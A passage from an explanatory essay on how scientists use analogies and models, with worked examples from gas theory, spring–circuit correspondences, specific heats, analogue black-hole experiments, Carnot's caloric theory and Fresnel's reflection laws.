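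Attraction lowers it. A molecule about to hit the wall has neighbours behind it but none in front, and their pull slows it down. In a denser gas, more neighbours pull on each molecule and more molecules arrive at the wall, so the loss of pressure grows with the square of the density. For one mole of gas (6.02 × 10²³ molecules), van der Waals's equation is

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here b is the volume made unavailable by the molecules' own size, a measures the strength of the attraction between molecules, and R is k multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole.

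For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the uncorrected formula gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. For this gas b is about 0.0427 litres, so the molecules have 0.9573 litres to move in, which raises the pressure to 26.1 bar. The constant a is about 3.64 in matching units, and subtracting 3.64 bar for attraction leaves 22.4 bar. The real pressure is about 22 bar, so the corrections reduce the error from roughly 13% to 2%.

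The value of b also gives an estimate of the molecules' size. Dividing it by four times the number of molecules gives the volume of one, and a ball of that volume has a diameter of about 0.32 millionths of a millimetre. Einstein's *Theoretical Atomism* (1915) puts the diameter of the smaller molecules at a few tenths of a millionth of a millimetre. The "positive" for diameter in the table is still only approximate, because atoms have no distinct surface at which to measure them. A teaching analogy quoted in *Atoms and ions are more like gas giant planets than billiard balls* compares them to planets whose atmospheres gradually thin out.

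Van der Waals's equation does worse with nitrogen. Under the same conditions, the uncorrected formula gives 24.94 bar and his equation, with the usual constants, gives 24.6. The real pressure is close to 24.9, so the correction makes the prediction less accurate. Nitrogen molecules have size and attract each other, but at this temperature the two effects nearly cancel, and the equation is too crude to predict the small difference. Moving a property from the neutral to the positive analogy doesn't guarantee that the first formula for it will be accurate.

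### What guides the sorting

Every source has far more properties than anyone can test, so it would help to know in advance which neutral ones deserve attention. In *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed one answer, based on how people interpret analogies. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between several ("the planet revolves around the sun"). She argues that an analogy carries over relations and drops attributes. In the arithmetical analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", the shared relation is that the second number is twice the first. "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good an analogy, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

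Some relations carry over better than others. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but people who compare an atom to the solar system conclude only that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, not that it is hotter. Gentner explains this difference by pointing out that mass belongs to a connected system. The masses, the distance and the force of attraction together determine how the bodies move, so a change in one affects the others. Temperature plays no part in this system. She calls the preference for connected relations *systematicity*.

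Gentner's systematicity principle gives sensible results for much of the gas table. A ball's colour is an isolated attribute, but its mass and diameter belong to a connected system of relations. A heavier ball at the same speed pushes harder on the wall, and larger balls collide more often and leave one another less room. A physicist who followed the principle in 1857 would have investigated diameter long before colour. The principle would have been less help with attraction, because billiard balls don't attract one another.

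An analogy can match a connected system of relations and still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which make it more plausible that simple organisms could live on Mars. Ancient Mars is the better candidate, because cold hinders life and the planet was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. But by systematicity, the comparison with present-day Mars should be stronger, because Mars is now frozen like the lakes and so matches more of the relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, requires people to check that an inference is structurally consistent, doesn't contradict what they know about the target, and is relevant to their goal if they have one.

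Paul Bartha's *articulation model* starts from the conclusion someone wants to draw and sets two conditions. *Prior association* requires a clearly stated link, within the source, between the properties the two systems share and the property to be carried over. *Potential for generalization* requires that there be no compelling reason for the same kind of link to fail in the target. Unlike Hesse, Bartha does not require the link to be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He knew that pointed metal attracted the fluid but not whether it attracted lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." No known cause connected the twelve properties with the attraction to points, but in the electrical fluid they regularly occurred together.

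Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, shows how the conditions work with rectangles. Suppose the length x and breadth y of a rectangle must add up to 20. Its area is x(20 − x), which is 75 for sides of 5 and 15, 99 for 9 and 11, and greatest, at 100, for a square. The link here is a proof, which depends on the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed sum and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Now consider boxes whose length, breadth and height add up to 30. They have a corresponding formula for volume, a corresponding fixed sum and a corresponding theorem for functions of two variables. Nothing the proof relied on is known to be missing, so it is plausible that a cube has the greatest volume. (It does: a cube with sides of 10 holds 1,000 units, and a box of 9 by 10 by 11 holds 990.)

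In the table, colour fails Bartha's first condition, since nothing links the colour of billiard balls to the pressure they exert. Diameter passes, because larger balls leave less room to move, and a physicist in 1857 knew of no reason why molecules should be different. The fact that liquids strongly resist compression even gave the analogy some support. For Bartha, passing makes the conclusion a serious possibility that deserves investigation, but he assigns it no probability. The ether would have passed too, since in 1857 nobody had a compelling reason to think that light could travel without a medium.

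### Whether any rule can do the sorting

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for better rules is misguided. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he begins with the simplest rule, that things that share some properties will share others. This rule allows far too many inferences. The dark depressions on the moon, for instance, look like seas but contain no water. Philosophers have responded with more elaborate rules, but Norton argues that each leaves some crucial step to intuition. In Bartha's model, someone still has to judge which differences are critical.

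Norton holds that a good analogical inference rests on a particular fact about the systems being compared, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain peaks catching the sun. He also calculated their height. If the moon is 2,000 miles across and a peak lights up 100 miles beyond the edge, the sunbeam, the moon's radius and the line from the centre to the peak form a right-angled triangle. The peak is then √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles, from the centre, and so about 5 miles high, though Galileo's own figure was four. The comparison with mountains on Earth made the inference easy to explain, but the calculation relies on the patterns being shadows cast by straight rays. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have used the example of a head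 turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

Norton's example of the atomic nucleus is closer to a correspondence table. Physicists in the 1930s compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid, and John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed three similarities in their textbook. In both systems, the volume is proportional to the number of particles, A, the energy needed to pull the particles apart is also proportional to A, and that energy has a surface correction proportional to A^(2/3). They also mentioned two differences. The molecules in a drop keep a minimum distance from each other, but no such limit was known for the particles in a nucleus. The molecules also obey classical mechanics, while the nuclear particles obey quantum mechanics.

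Blatt and Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial", but they tested its consequences rather than weighing its three similarities against its two differences. The model placed the energy levels of nuclei too far apart, but it did well on fission, the splitting of a nucleus. The electrical repulsion among Z protons grows as Z²/A^(1/3), and the surface energy that holds the nucleus together grows as A^(2/3), so the ratio between them depends on Z²/A. The model predicts that a nucleus becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches 42.2. For uranium-238 it is 92²/238, or 35.6, which is close enough to the limit for a disturbance to split the nucleus. The same table of similarities and differences thus supported one good inference and one bad one, so an overall score for the analogy would probably not have been informative.

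Engineers treat the *Reynolds analogy* in the same way. It assumes that a fluid in a pipe transfers heat to the wall by the same process by which it loses momentum through friction. Engineers can then estimate heat transfer from friction, which is easier to measure. Measurements showed that these estimates are roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fail for liquids and for laminar flow.

Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy and says he never meant to supply one. His main objection to Norton is that people often reach the fact of analogy last. Someone can reason from rectangles to boxes before knowing the theorem that covers any number of dimensions, and inserting that theorem as a premise would distort the argument. He also points to nineteenth-century physicists who compared the spectral lines of hydrogen to the tones of a tuning fork or a string, and looked for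 whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like that, so on Norton's account their inference had no warrant, although many people at the time reasonably thought it worth pursuing.

Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, accepts this consequence, that the inference was a fallacy because the fact the physicists presumed was false. He says he was asking what makes an inference good, not how scientists find one, and that scientists can rely on a fact of analogy without being able to state it. He also grants that an account with both formal and factual elements, such as Bartha's, "could be quite useful in practical investigations".

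The hydrogen case shows why both are needed. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney noticed that the frequencies of three of hydrogen's four visible lines stand in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were harmonics of one fundamental tone. Nobody could then look inside an atom, so knowing that the inference was good only if atoms vibrate like strings would not have helped him decide what to do next. He could have used Bartha's conditions to see that the idea deserved a test. But the remaining visible line would have to be harmonic number 30.24, and harmonic numbers must be whole. Norton is right that the three matching ratios could not make up for a false premise about atoms.

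Bartha's conditions help us choose which neutral rows to investigate with little effort, and they immediately rule out properties like colour. A row that passes remains neutral until somebody has studied the target. Norton's argument gives us a reason to add a column to the table for the fact about the target that each conclusion relies on. For the pressure formula, the entry would be that molecules deliver momentum to the walls at the rate calculated for the balls. For van der Waals's first correction, it would be that molecules can't overlap, and for his second, that they attract one another. An entry such as "gases are like billiard balls" would be useless, because no measurement could show where it fails.

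## Testing the calculus

Anyone who uses a correspondence table assumes that the target obeys the borrowed formulas. A researcher can test this assumption without deciding what the symbols stand for, by deriving a result that holds under any interpretation and measuring it in the target. Frequencies and ratios are good candidates. For example, a researcher can count how often a needle swings without knowing what moves it.

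### A spring and a circuit

If you pull a mass on a spring to one side and let go, the spring pulls it back, inertia carries it past the middle, and friction makes each swing smaller than the last. Electric charge can swing in much the same way. If you connect a charged capacitor to a coil, the charge flows out through the coil. The coil opposes any change in the current, so the current keeps flowing after the capacitor is empty and charges it again with the opposite polarity. The resistance of the wire gradually drains the energy.

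Both systems obey the equation

ay″ + by′ + cy = 0

where y′ is how fast y is changing and y″ is how fast y′ is changing. LibreTexts' *Analogies Between an m-c-k Mechanical System and an LRC Electrical Circuit* gives the correspondence:

| Symbol | Mass on a spring | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| y | Position of the mass | Charge on the capacitor |
| a | Mass | Inductance of the coil |
| b | Friction | Resistance |
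| c | Stiffness of the spring | 1 divided by the capacitance |

Suppose b is zero and y varies as a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second. Then y″ is −ω²y, and the equation reduces to c = aω², so ω is √(c/a). A mass of 1 kilogram on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre swings at √(100/1), or 10 radians per second, about 1.6 swings a second. For a coil of 1 henry and a capacitor of 0.01 farads, c is 1/0.01, or 100, and the frequency is again 10 radians per second.

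Friction makes another test possible. If b is 2 in both systems, the equation implies that each swing is about 53% as large as the one before. A mass that starts 10 centimetres from the middle comes back to 5.3 centimetres and then to 2.8, and a charge of 10 millicoulombs falls to 5.3 and then 2.8 millicoulombs.

A circuit that passes these tests obeys the equation, as far as anyone can tell, but this doesn't show that inductance is the only counterpart of mass. In the earlier cart example, the counterpart was capacitance. *Analogous Electrical and Mechanical Systems* lists both correspondences, and both work. Under the one used for the cart, 1 kilogram becomes 1 farad and the spring becomes a coil of 0.01 henries, which also gives 10 radians per second. Someone who could measure only the frequency of a sealed circuit couldn't tell which component corresponded to the mass.

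Measuring the frequency can still expose a mistake in the correspondence. For example, it is easy to forget that stiffness corresponds to *one divided by* the capacitance. The accepted manuscript of *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2017) compares a circuit's frequency, 1/√(LC), with that of a pendulum, which it gives as 1/√(Lg), where L is now the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The pendulum's frequency should be √(g/L). By the manuscript's formula, a one-metre pendulum would take almost 20 seconds to swing back and forth, but a real one takes two.

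The shared equation holds only within limits. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* points out that a spring's force is proportional to its extension only for a small pull, and that a hard enough pull breaks the spring. The equation also assumes that friction is proportional to speed. Such friction reduces each swing by the same fraction, so if the first swing is 10 and the second is 9, the next two are 8.1 and 7.3. Ordinary rubbing on a table takes off a fixed amount each time, so the swings go 10, 9, 8, 7 and soon stop. The two sequences differ only from the third swing, so a test of the equation has to run at least that long.

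A circuit has limits that nobody could work out by stretching a spring, such as the voltage at which the capacitor's insulation fails. Sterrett writes in *Experimentation on Analogue Models* that researchers who seriously use such models treat the limitations and corrections as part of the model.

### The wrong ratio for air

The calculus of the billiard-ball gas failed one of its first tests. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat if the gas is free to expand than if its volume is fixed, and the theory predicts the ratio between the two amounts.

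1. By a theorem of classical mechanics, each independent way in which a molecule can hold energy gets the same average share, kT/2. A molecule with f such ways therefore holds fkT/2.
2. For one mole of gas, this adds up to fRT/2. Warming the gas by one degree at a fixed volume takes fR/2.
3. At a fixed pressure, the gas also pushes back its surroundings as it expands. Since pV = RT, this takes a further R for each degree.
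4. The ratio is (fR/2 + R) divided by fR/2, which is (f + 2)/f.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the f ways of holding energy are. A perfectly smooth ball has three, one for each direction in which it can travel, because collisions can't change its spin. The ratio should then be 5/3, or about 1.67. Rough balls set each other spinning when they collide, which adds three more ways and makes the ratio 8/6, or about 1.33. Maxwell used a value of about 1.408 for air, which physicists could calculate from the speed of sound because that speed grows with the square root of the ratio. At 0 °C, sound travels through air at 331 metres per second, compared with a predicted speed of about 361 for smooth balls and 323 for rough ones.

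Maxwell reported the failure in his first paper on gases, in 1859. He concluded that particles that exchange energy between travel and spin "could not possibly satisfy the known relation between the two specific heats" (quoted in Stacey, 2021, *On Feynman's Discussion of Classical Physics Failing at Specific Heat*). He still had no solution in 1875, when he called the problem "the greatest difficulty which the kinetic theory of gases has yet encountered" in *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies*. He also explained why the pressure formula had worked anyway. Pressure depends only on the energy with which molecules travel, while heat capacity depends on all their energy, so the success with pressure was no evidence about the rest of that energy.

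Solving (f + 2)/f = 1.408 for f gives 4.9, so molecules seemed to have five ways to hold energy. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an interpretation that accounts for five, in which a molecule is a rigid dumbbell that can travel in three directions and tumble about two axes. Spin about the line through both atoms doesn't count. The ratio is then 7/5, or 1.4. Einstein derived the same value in the *Kinetic Theory Lecture Notes* in the Einstein Papers and noted that it was correct for the gases chemists regard as diatomic (having two atoms per molecule). Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up almost all of air, are diatomic.

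Correcting the shape of Maxwell's molecules is not enough to save the calculus, because the light that hot gases give off shows that molecules also have many internal motions. In 1886 the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, whom Stacey quotes, objected that all of these should take a share of the energy too. Even a single vibration, with the two atoms moving together and apart as if on a spring, adds two ways of holding energy, one for the motion and one for the stretched spring. Goshen College's *Energy and degrees of freedom* counts seven ways in total, which lowers the ratio to 9/7, or 1.29, so the more realistic dumbbell fits the measurements worse than the rigid one.

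Physicists disagreed about which part of the theory to blame. Kelvin (1901), in *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, named the equal sharing of energy as one of two clouds over physics. He suspected that the theorem was false, and his secretary William Anderson worked through more than 5,000 impacts for him by drawing and arithmetic. James Jeans accepted the theorem but denied that all of a molecule's motions had reached the equilibrium the theorem assumes. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs thought it unsafe to build on any hypothesis about what matter is made of. His 1902 book kept classical mechanics and did without molecules, but the eventual solution was nearly the opposite, to keep the molecules and replace the mechanics.

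They all had the same evidence, a failed prediction that followed from several assumptions together: the shape of the molecule, the laws of mechanics, the theorem about how energy is shared, and equilibrium. A wrong result shows that at least one of these is false, but not which. Duhem, the critic of models, stated this as a general principle in 1906.

Measurements at other temperatures helped to separate the assumptions. The value of f inferred from hydrogen's heat capacity changes with temperature, although f is a count that should stay fixed whatever shape the molecule has. Below about 60 kelvin, according to XYZ Homework's *Heat capacity and equipartition of energy*, hydrogen has the heat capacity of a gas of single atoms, 1.5R, as if f were 3. At room temperature, FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Specific Heats* reports a heat capacity of 2.47R, which makes f nearly 5. At high temperatures,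 the heat capacity of diatomic gases climbs towards 3.5R, as if f were 7. No choice of shape could reproduce these changes, so changing the interpretation again was pointless.

The fault lay in classical mechanics. In quantum mechanics a molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps, and the size of a step is Planck's constant times the frequency of the vibration. Physicists could get that frequency from the molecule's spectrum, so they could calculate the temperature at which a vibration should start to contribute to the heat capacity without using heat measurements. For nitrogen, one step is about 11 times kT at room temperature, and hardly any collisions are energetic enough to supply it. The vibration then contributes less than 0.2% of its classical share. At around 3,350 kelvin, where a step equals kT, it contributes 92%.

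So the two atoms and the vibrations that Tait inferred from the spectra were real, but the rigidity was not. Boltzmann's dumbbell gave the right ratio at room temperature partly because one false assumption, that molecules can't vibrate, made up for another, that a vibration can hold any amount of energy. A researcher who repairs a failed prediction by changing the interpretation should therefore test a new prediction, preferably one, like the effect of temperature, that doesn't depend on the repair.

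### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists studying gases could go back and measure the target, but it is much less clear what they can learn if they can experiment only on the source.

Researchers can learn a lot about a target from experiments on a source when they can also study the target directly. Sterrett describes a laboratory model of Lake Superior, 300,000 times smaller than the lake horizontally but only 1,000 times smaller vertically. The model is badly out of proportion, but its builders had matched the ratios that govern waves and the effect of the Earth's rotation. Waves in shallow water slow down with the square root of the depth, so they travel about 32 times more slowly in the model, over distances 300,000 times shorter. Events in the model should therefore happen about 9,500 times faster, so a day on the lake corresponds to about nine seconds in the model. Researchers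 can check the results by measuring currents in the lake itself.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with Einstein's account of curved space and time, and calculated that black holes should glow faintly. Nobody can test this calculation on a real black hole. One with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, some 40 million times colder than the microwave radiation that fills space. *On the nature of the black hole information problem*, a 2025 paper, concludes that experimental confirmation may be out of reach for the foreseeable future.

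In 1981 the Canadian physicist William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. If water flows faster than sound travels through it, no sound can get back upstream. Physicists call such a flow a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) recount in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that Unruh had used the image of a fish screaming in a waterfall in a 1972 seminar.

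Unruh showed that sound in a suitable flow obeys the same wave equation as a simple field near a black hole. A key term in both cases is c² − v². For the fluid, c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. For the black hole, c is the speed of light and v² is 2GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the black hole's mass and r the distance from its centre. The horizon, the boundary from which nothing gets out, is where v equals c. Hawking's derivation then applies to the fluid line by line, and the dumb hole should emit sound with a temperature that depends on how steeply the flow speeds up at the horizon. If the flow gains 1 metre per second over a millimetre, the temperature is 1.2 billionths of a kelvin.

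Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, looked for this effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum fluid. In 2016 he reported quantum correlations between particles of sound on the two sides of the horizon, a sign that they had arisen in pairs. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported that the emitted sound had the expected spectrum, at a temperature of about 0.35 billionths of a kelvin. Earlier experiments with water tanks had shown the effect only when incoming waves triggered it, whereas a black hole would have to radiate without such a trigger. The quantum evidence is still delicate, and *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) treats observing these pairs under realistic laboratory conditions as an open question.

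Physicists disagree about what the fluid results, even if correct, mean for black holes. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), by Dardashti, Thébault, Winsberg and Stephan Hartmann, quotes Steinhauer calling such work "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction" and the physicist Daniel Harlow saying it "won't teach us anything about black holes".

The case for confirmation starts from a weak point in Hawking's derivation. If we trace the escaping radiation back towards the horizon, its wavelength shrinks until it falls below the scale at which anyone trusts the equations. Fluids have the same problem, because at the distance between atoms there is no longer a continuous fluid for the equation to describe, but in a fluid physicists can test whether this spoils the effect. Dardashti and colleagues combined such experiments with theoretical arguments, notably by Unruh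 and Ralf Schützhold, that under certain conditions the short-distance details don't matter. If quite different fluids all radiate as predicted, they argued, this supports the theoretical arguments, and through them the claim that black holes radiate. They added that experimenters had not yet reached that point. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, went further, arguing that a condensate can plausibly stand in for a black hole, much as a sample stands in for others of its kind in an ordinary experiment.

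Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. They distinguish the claim that anything our current theory of black holes accurately describes will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Experiments on fluids can support the first claim, but inferring the second from it requires assuming that the theory accurately describes actual black holes, which is what the discovery of Hawking radiation was supposed to show. They point out that the case of a pendulum and a circuit is different, because physicists can check that each obeys the shared equation. They also note that Unruh and Schützhold's argument assumes a violation of relativity at very short distances, which other experiments have made unlikely.

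An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Let U be the claim that some general principle protects the radiation from short-distance physics in any system with a horizon. Suppose a physicist gives U a probability of 50%, and thinks black holes radiate with a probability of 90% if U is true and 50% if it is false. Her overall probability that they radiate is 70%. If experiments on fluids raise her probability for U to 80%, her probability that black holes radiate rises to 82%. Even certainty about U would raise it only to 90%, since the theory may be wrong about black holes for other reasons. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* likewise finds that, under plausible assumptions, even experiments on an enormous variety of fluids would not give conclusive confirmation. Crowther and colleagues would object to the gap between 90% and 50%, which assumes that black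 holes are the kind of system U covers. If the two probabilities were equal, no experiment on a fluid would change her probability that black holes radiate.

Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the charge of circularity amounts to scepticism about all induction. That seems too quick, because one can trust induction in general and still doubt a particular theory in conditions where nobody has tested it. Crowther and colleagues also claim too much when they say that the experiments neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. Suppose every fluid had stopped radiating as soon as its equation failed at short distances. Most physicists would presumably have become less confident in Hawking's prediction, and with good reason. If so, the rules of probability require the opposite result to raise their confidence, at least slightly.

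Nappo and Cangiotti defend a position of about this strength. They point out that, by the reasoning behind the charge of circularity, Galileo would have had no evidence for mountains on the moon, because nobody had independently confirmed that light travels in straight lines there. In their view, the support comes from physical similarities that experts can recognise without accepting Hawking's theory. Both systems have a stable horizon and waves with a maximum speed, and in both, unknown or different physics may take over at short distances. A large number of fluids adds little by itself. The support depends on how well an experiment reproduces the short-distance problem, and they expect significant confirmation only from direct observation. Their argument also assumes that there is no critical difference between the systems. To support this, they cite Unruh's remark that it is hard to imagine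 what such a difference could be. The remark is weak support, because nobody has a tested theory of gravity at those distances that could show what differences are possible.

The experiments also leave a large part of black-hole physics untested. Hawking's derivation never uses Einstein's equation, which governs how space and time respond to matter, and a flowing fluid doesn't obey it. Even *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025), which makes the optimistic case, limits what the laboratory can validate to the behaviour of fields on a given background. The experiments therefore don't test whether a real black hole shrinks as it radiates, because that depends on gravity itself.

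Independent evidence for the theory would make the fluids more informative. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that such evidence exists for the early universe, because many cosmological observations support the same combination of quantum fields and curved space. Crowther and colleagues had discounted the main example, the pattern of density variations in the early universe, because rival accounts also predict it, including one that does not use the theory.

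There may be some hope of a direct test. Smaller black holes are hotter, and the Fermi space telescope, in orbit since 2008, has searched for radiation from small ones left over from the beginning of the universe. Crowther and colleagues accept that if astronomers detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, physicists could then use fluids to study black holes in the ordinary way, as they use circuits to study springs.

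## Testing the interpretation

Researchers can test an interpretation by measuring a property on which it disagrees with another interpretation of the same calculus, using a method that doesn't rely on either. The neutral rows of a correspondence table are a good place to look for such a property.

It is easy to choose a method that assumes the answer. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a steam engine uses up heat, and he calculates the heat reaching the condenser by assuming that it equals the heat that left the boiler. His figures will agree with the theory that engines use up no heat, whatever the engine does.

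### One engine, two theories of heat

Carnot believed the caloric theory, which treats heat as a fluid, when he compared a heat engine to a waterfall. This was reasonable in 1824, because heat spreads from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton counts caloric among the analogies that looked quite strong until new facts came in. Joseph Fourier had also worked out a very successful mathematical theory of how heat spreads through solid bodies. But when heat merely spreads, no work is done and none of the heat disappears, so Fourier's success couldn't show what happens in an engine.

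Carnot's main result was that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives it, so steam, air and alcohol vapour are equally good working substances in principle. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, sets out the proof, which uses a reversible engine, one that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

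By the modern formula, a reversible engine running between 400 and 300 kelvin (127 and 27 °C) turns 1 − 300/400, or 25%, of the heat it receives into work, which is 250 joules for every 1,000 joules of heat. Suppose somebody builds a better engine, which gets 300 joules of work from the same heat, and uses it to drive the reversible engine backwards.

| | If heat is conserved | If heat turns into work |
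|---|---|---|
| Reversible engine: heat taken from the hot body | 1,000 J | 1,000 J |
| Reversible engine: work delivered | 250 J | 250 J |
| Reversible engine: heat passed to the cold body | 1,000 J | 750 J |
| Better engine: heat passed to the cold body | 1,000 J | 700 J |
| Both together: work left over | 50 J | 50 J |
| Both together: heat lost by the cold body | None | 50 J |

In Carnot's column, the better engine takes 1,000 joules of heat down and the reversed engine brings 1,000 back up. Both bodies end as they began, but 50 joules of work are left over. Carnot thought it impossible to get work from nothing, so he concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one. Two reversible engines must also be equally efficient, since otherwise the better one could drive the other backwards.

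The other column contains no such contradiction, because the extra 50 joules of work come from the cold body's heat. Carnot's proof therefore fails if heat can turn into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson restored his result around 1850 by adding a premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. In one version, no engine can keep turning heat from a single body into work with no other effect, which is what the two engines together would do.

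Norton calls Carnot's belief in conserved heat a "fortuitous error". Someone who knows that engines turn heat into work would naturally look for one that turns all of its heat into work. Carnot thought that no heat was used up, so he looked for the source of the work in the passage of heat from a hot body to a cold one, and saw that the cold body was essential.

The theories give different values for the heat that reaches the cold body, 1,000 joules in one column and 750 in the other. *Heat, work and subtle fluids* (Young, 2015) recounts James Joule's 1845 claim that less heat reaches an engine's condenser than leaves its boiler. His best experiments, however, used work to produce heat. Falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a vessel of water, and friction warmed the water. Joule had to know the weights, the distance they fell, the rise in temperature and how much water would have the same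 heat capacity as the vessel and its contents. None of these quantities depended on what heat is.

In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), Joule concluded that warming a pound of water by 1 °F takes the work of 772 pounds falling one foot. He got almost the same figure by stirring mercury and by rubbing cast iron on cast iron, after subtracting the energy the iron lost as sound. The averages of his five series of experiments ran from 772.7 to 776.0. If friction only squeezed out caloric already in a material, it would be a strange coincidence for water, mercury and iron to give up the same amount for the same work.

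Joule had wanted to add that friction converts mechanical power into heat, but he took the sentence out after a referee for the Royal Society objected. The referee's report is in Michael Faraday's handwriting. Faraday complained that a fixed ratio between heat and work doesn't prove that they can turn into each other. Young thinks Faraday ignored a good deal of other evidence, which seems fair, but Faraday was partly right. The paddle wheel showed that friction creates heat, which is enough to refute the conservation of heat, but it didn't show that an engine destroys heat. The Alsatian engineer Gustave-Adolphe Hirn later measured the heat entering and leaving working steam engines and found that some of it had disappeared.

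Carnot had privately come to the same view. Young quotes a note found among Carnot's papers: "When a hypothesis no longer suffices to explain phenomena, it should be abandoned."

Even the waterfall can be saved, as Bagnoli (2016) points out, by taking the thing that falls to be entropy. When heat enters or leaves a body at a steady temperature, the change in the body's entropy is the heat divided by the absolute temperature. The reversible engine takes in 1,000/400, or 2.5 joules per kelvin, and gives out 750/300, which is also 2.5. Multiplying this by the drop of 100 kelvin gives the 250 joules of work, just as the work of a waterfall is proportional to its height. Carnot was right that something passes through an ideal engine undiminished, but it wasn't heat. (Real engines also create entropy, whereas waterfalls don't create water.)

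### Reflected light without an elastic ether

Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out in the early 1820s how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He thought of light as a sideways vibration in the ether, which he took to be elastic. Let i be the angle at which a ray arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Leaving aside signs, the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, is

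sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) for light that vibrates parallel to the surface, and

tan(i − r)/tan(i + r) for light that vibrates in the plane of the incoming and reflected rays.

Brightness is the square of the amplitude. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28°, and the formulas give reflections of 9.2% and 0.8%. At about 56° the two angles add up to 90°, where the tangent is infinite, so the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates in the plane of the rays. Photographers use this to remove reflections from a shop window with a polarizing filter.

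Fresnel took the amplitude to measure the motion of the ether, whereas in Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an electric field. Both use the same formulas, so measuring reflected brightness could not help anyone choose between the two interpretations.

The elastic ether can be tested by looking for a second kind of wave. An elastic solid also carries waves that squeeze and stretch the material along their direction of travel, as some earthquake waves do in rock. If the ether were such a solid, light striking glass at an angle should produce some of these waves, but nobody ever found any. Physicists who kept the elastic ether had to give it peculiar properties to explain why these waves were missing, while Maxwell's equations allow no such waves in empty space.

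In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested a different neutral property, the ether's motion relative to the Earth. They split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back along perpendicular paths about 11 metres long, and recombined them into a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the Earth moved through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of a band. They found a shift of at most a twentieth of that.

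This still didn't rule out every ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz eventually developed this idea into a theory that predicted the same measurements as Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity, so no experiment could decide between them. Physicists gave up the ether mainly because Einstein's theory didn't need it.

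Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, accepts that Fresnel's laws survived but rejects the common claim among philosophers that Maxwell or his followers gave up the ether before Einstein did. On this account, Fresnel's formulas outlasted two interpretations, one based on an elastic ether and a later one based on an electromagnetic ether.

### Particles that can't be told apart

The billiard-ball picture of a gas was wrong in a less obvious way. Gases do consist of particles, but identical molecules, unlike billiard balls, cannot be told apart. Few people would have thought to question this part of the analogy. The correspondence table had a row for it, but no step in the derivation of the pressure uses that row.

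Drop two balls at random into two boxes. There are four equally likely arrangements: both on the left, both on the right, ball 1 on the left with ball 2 on the right, and the reverse. The balls share a box half the time. Now replace the balls with two identical bosons, a class of quantum particles that includes particles of light, and the boxes with two quantum states. There are only three arrangements, because swapping the particles doesn't produce a new one. If all three are equally likely, the particles share a state two thirds of the time. (Identical electrons belong to another class, the fermions, which never share a state, so they would have only one arrangement.)

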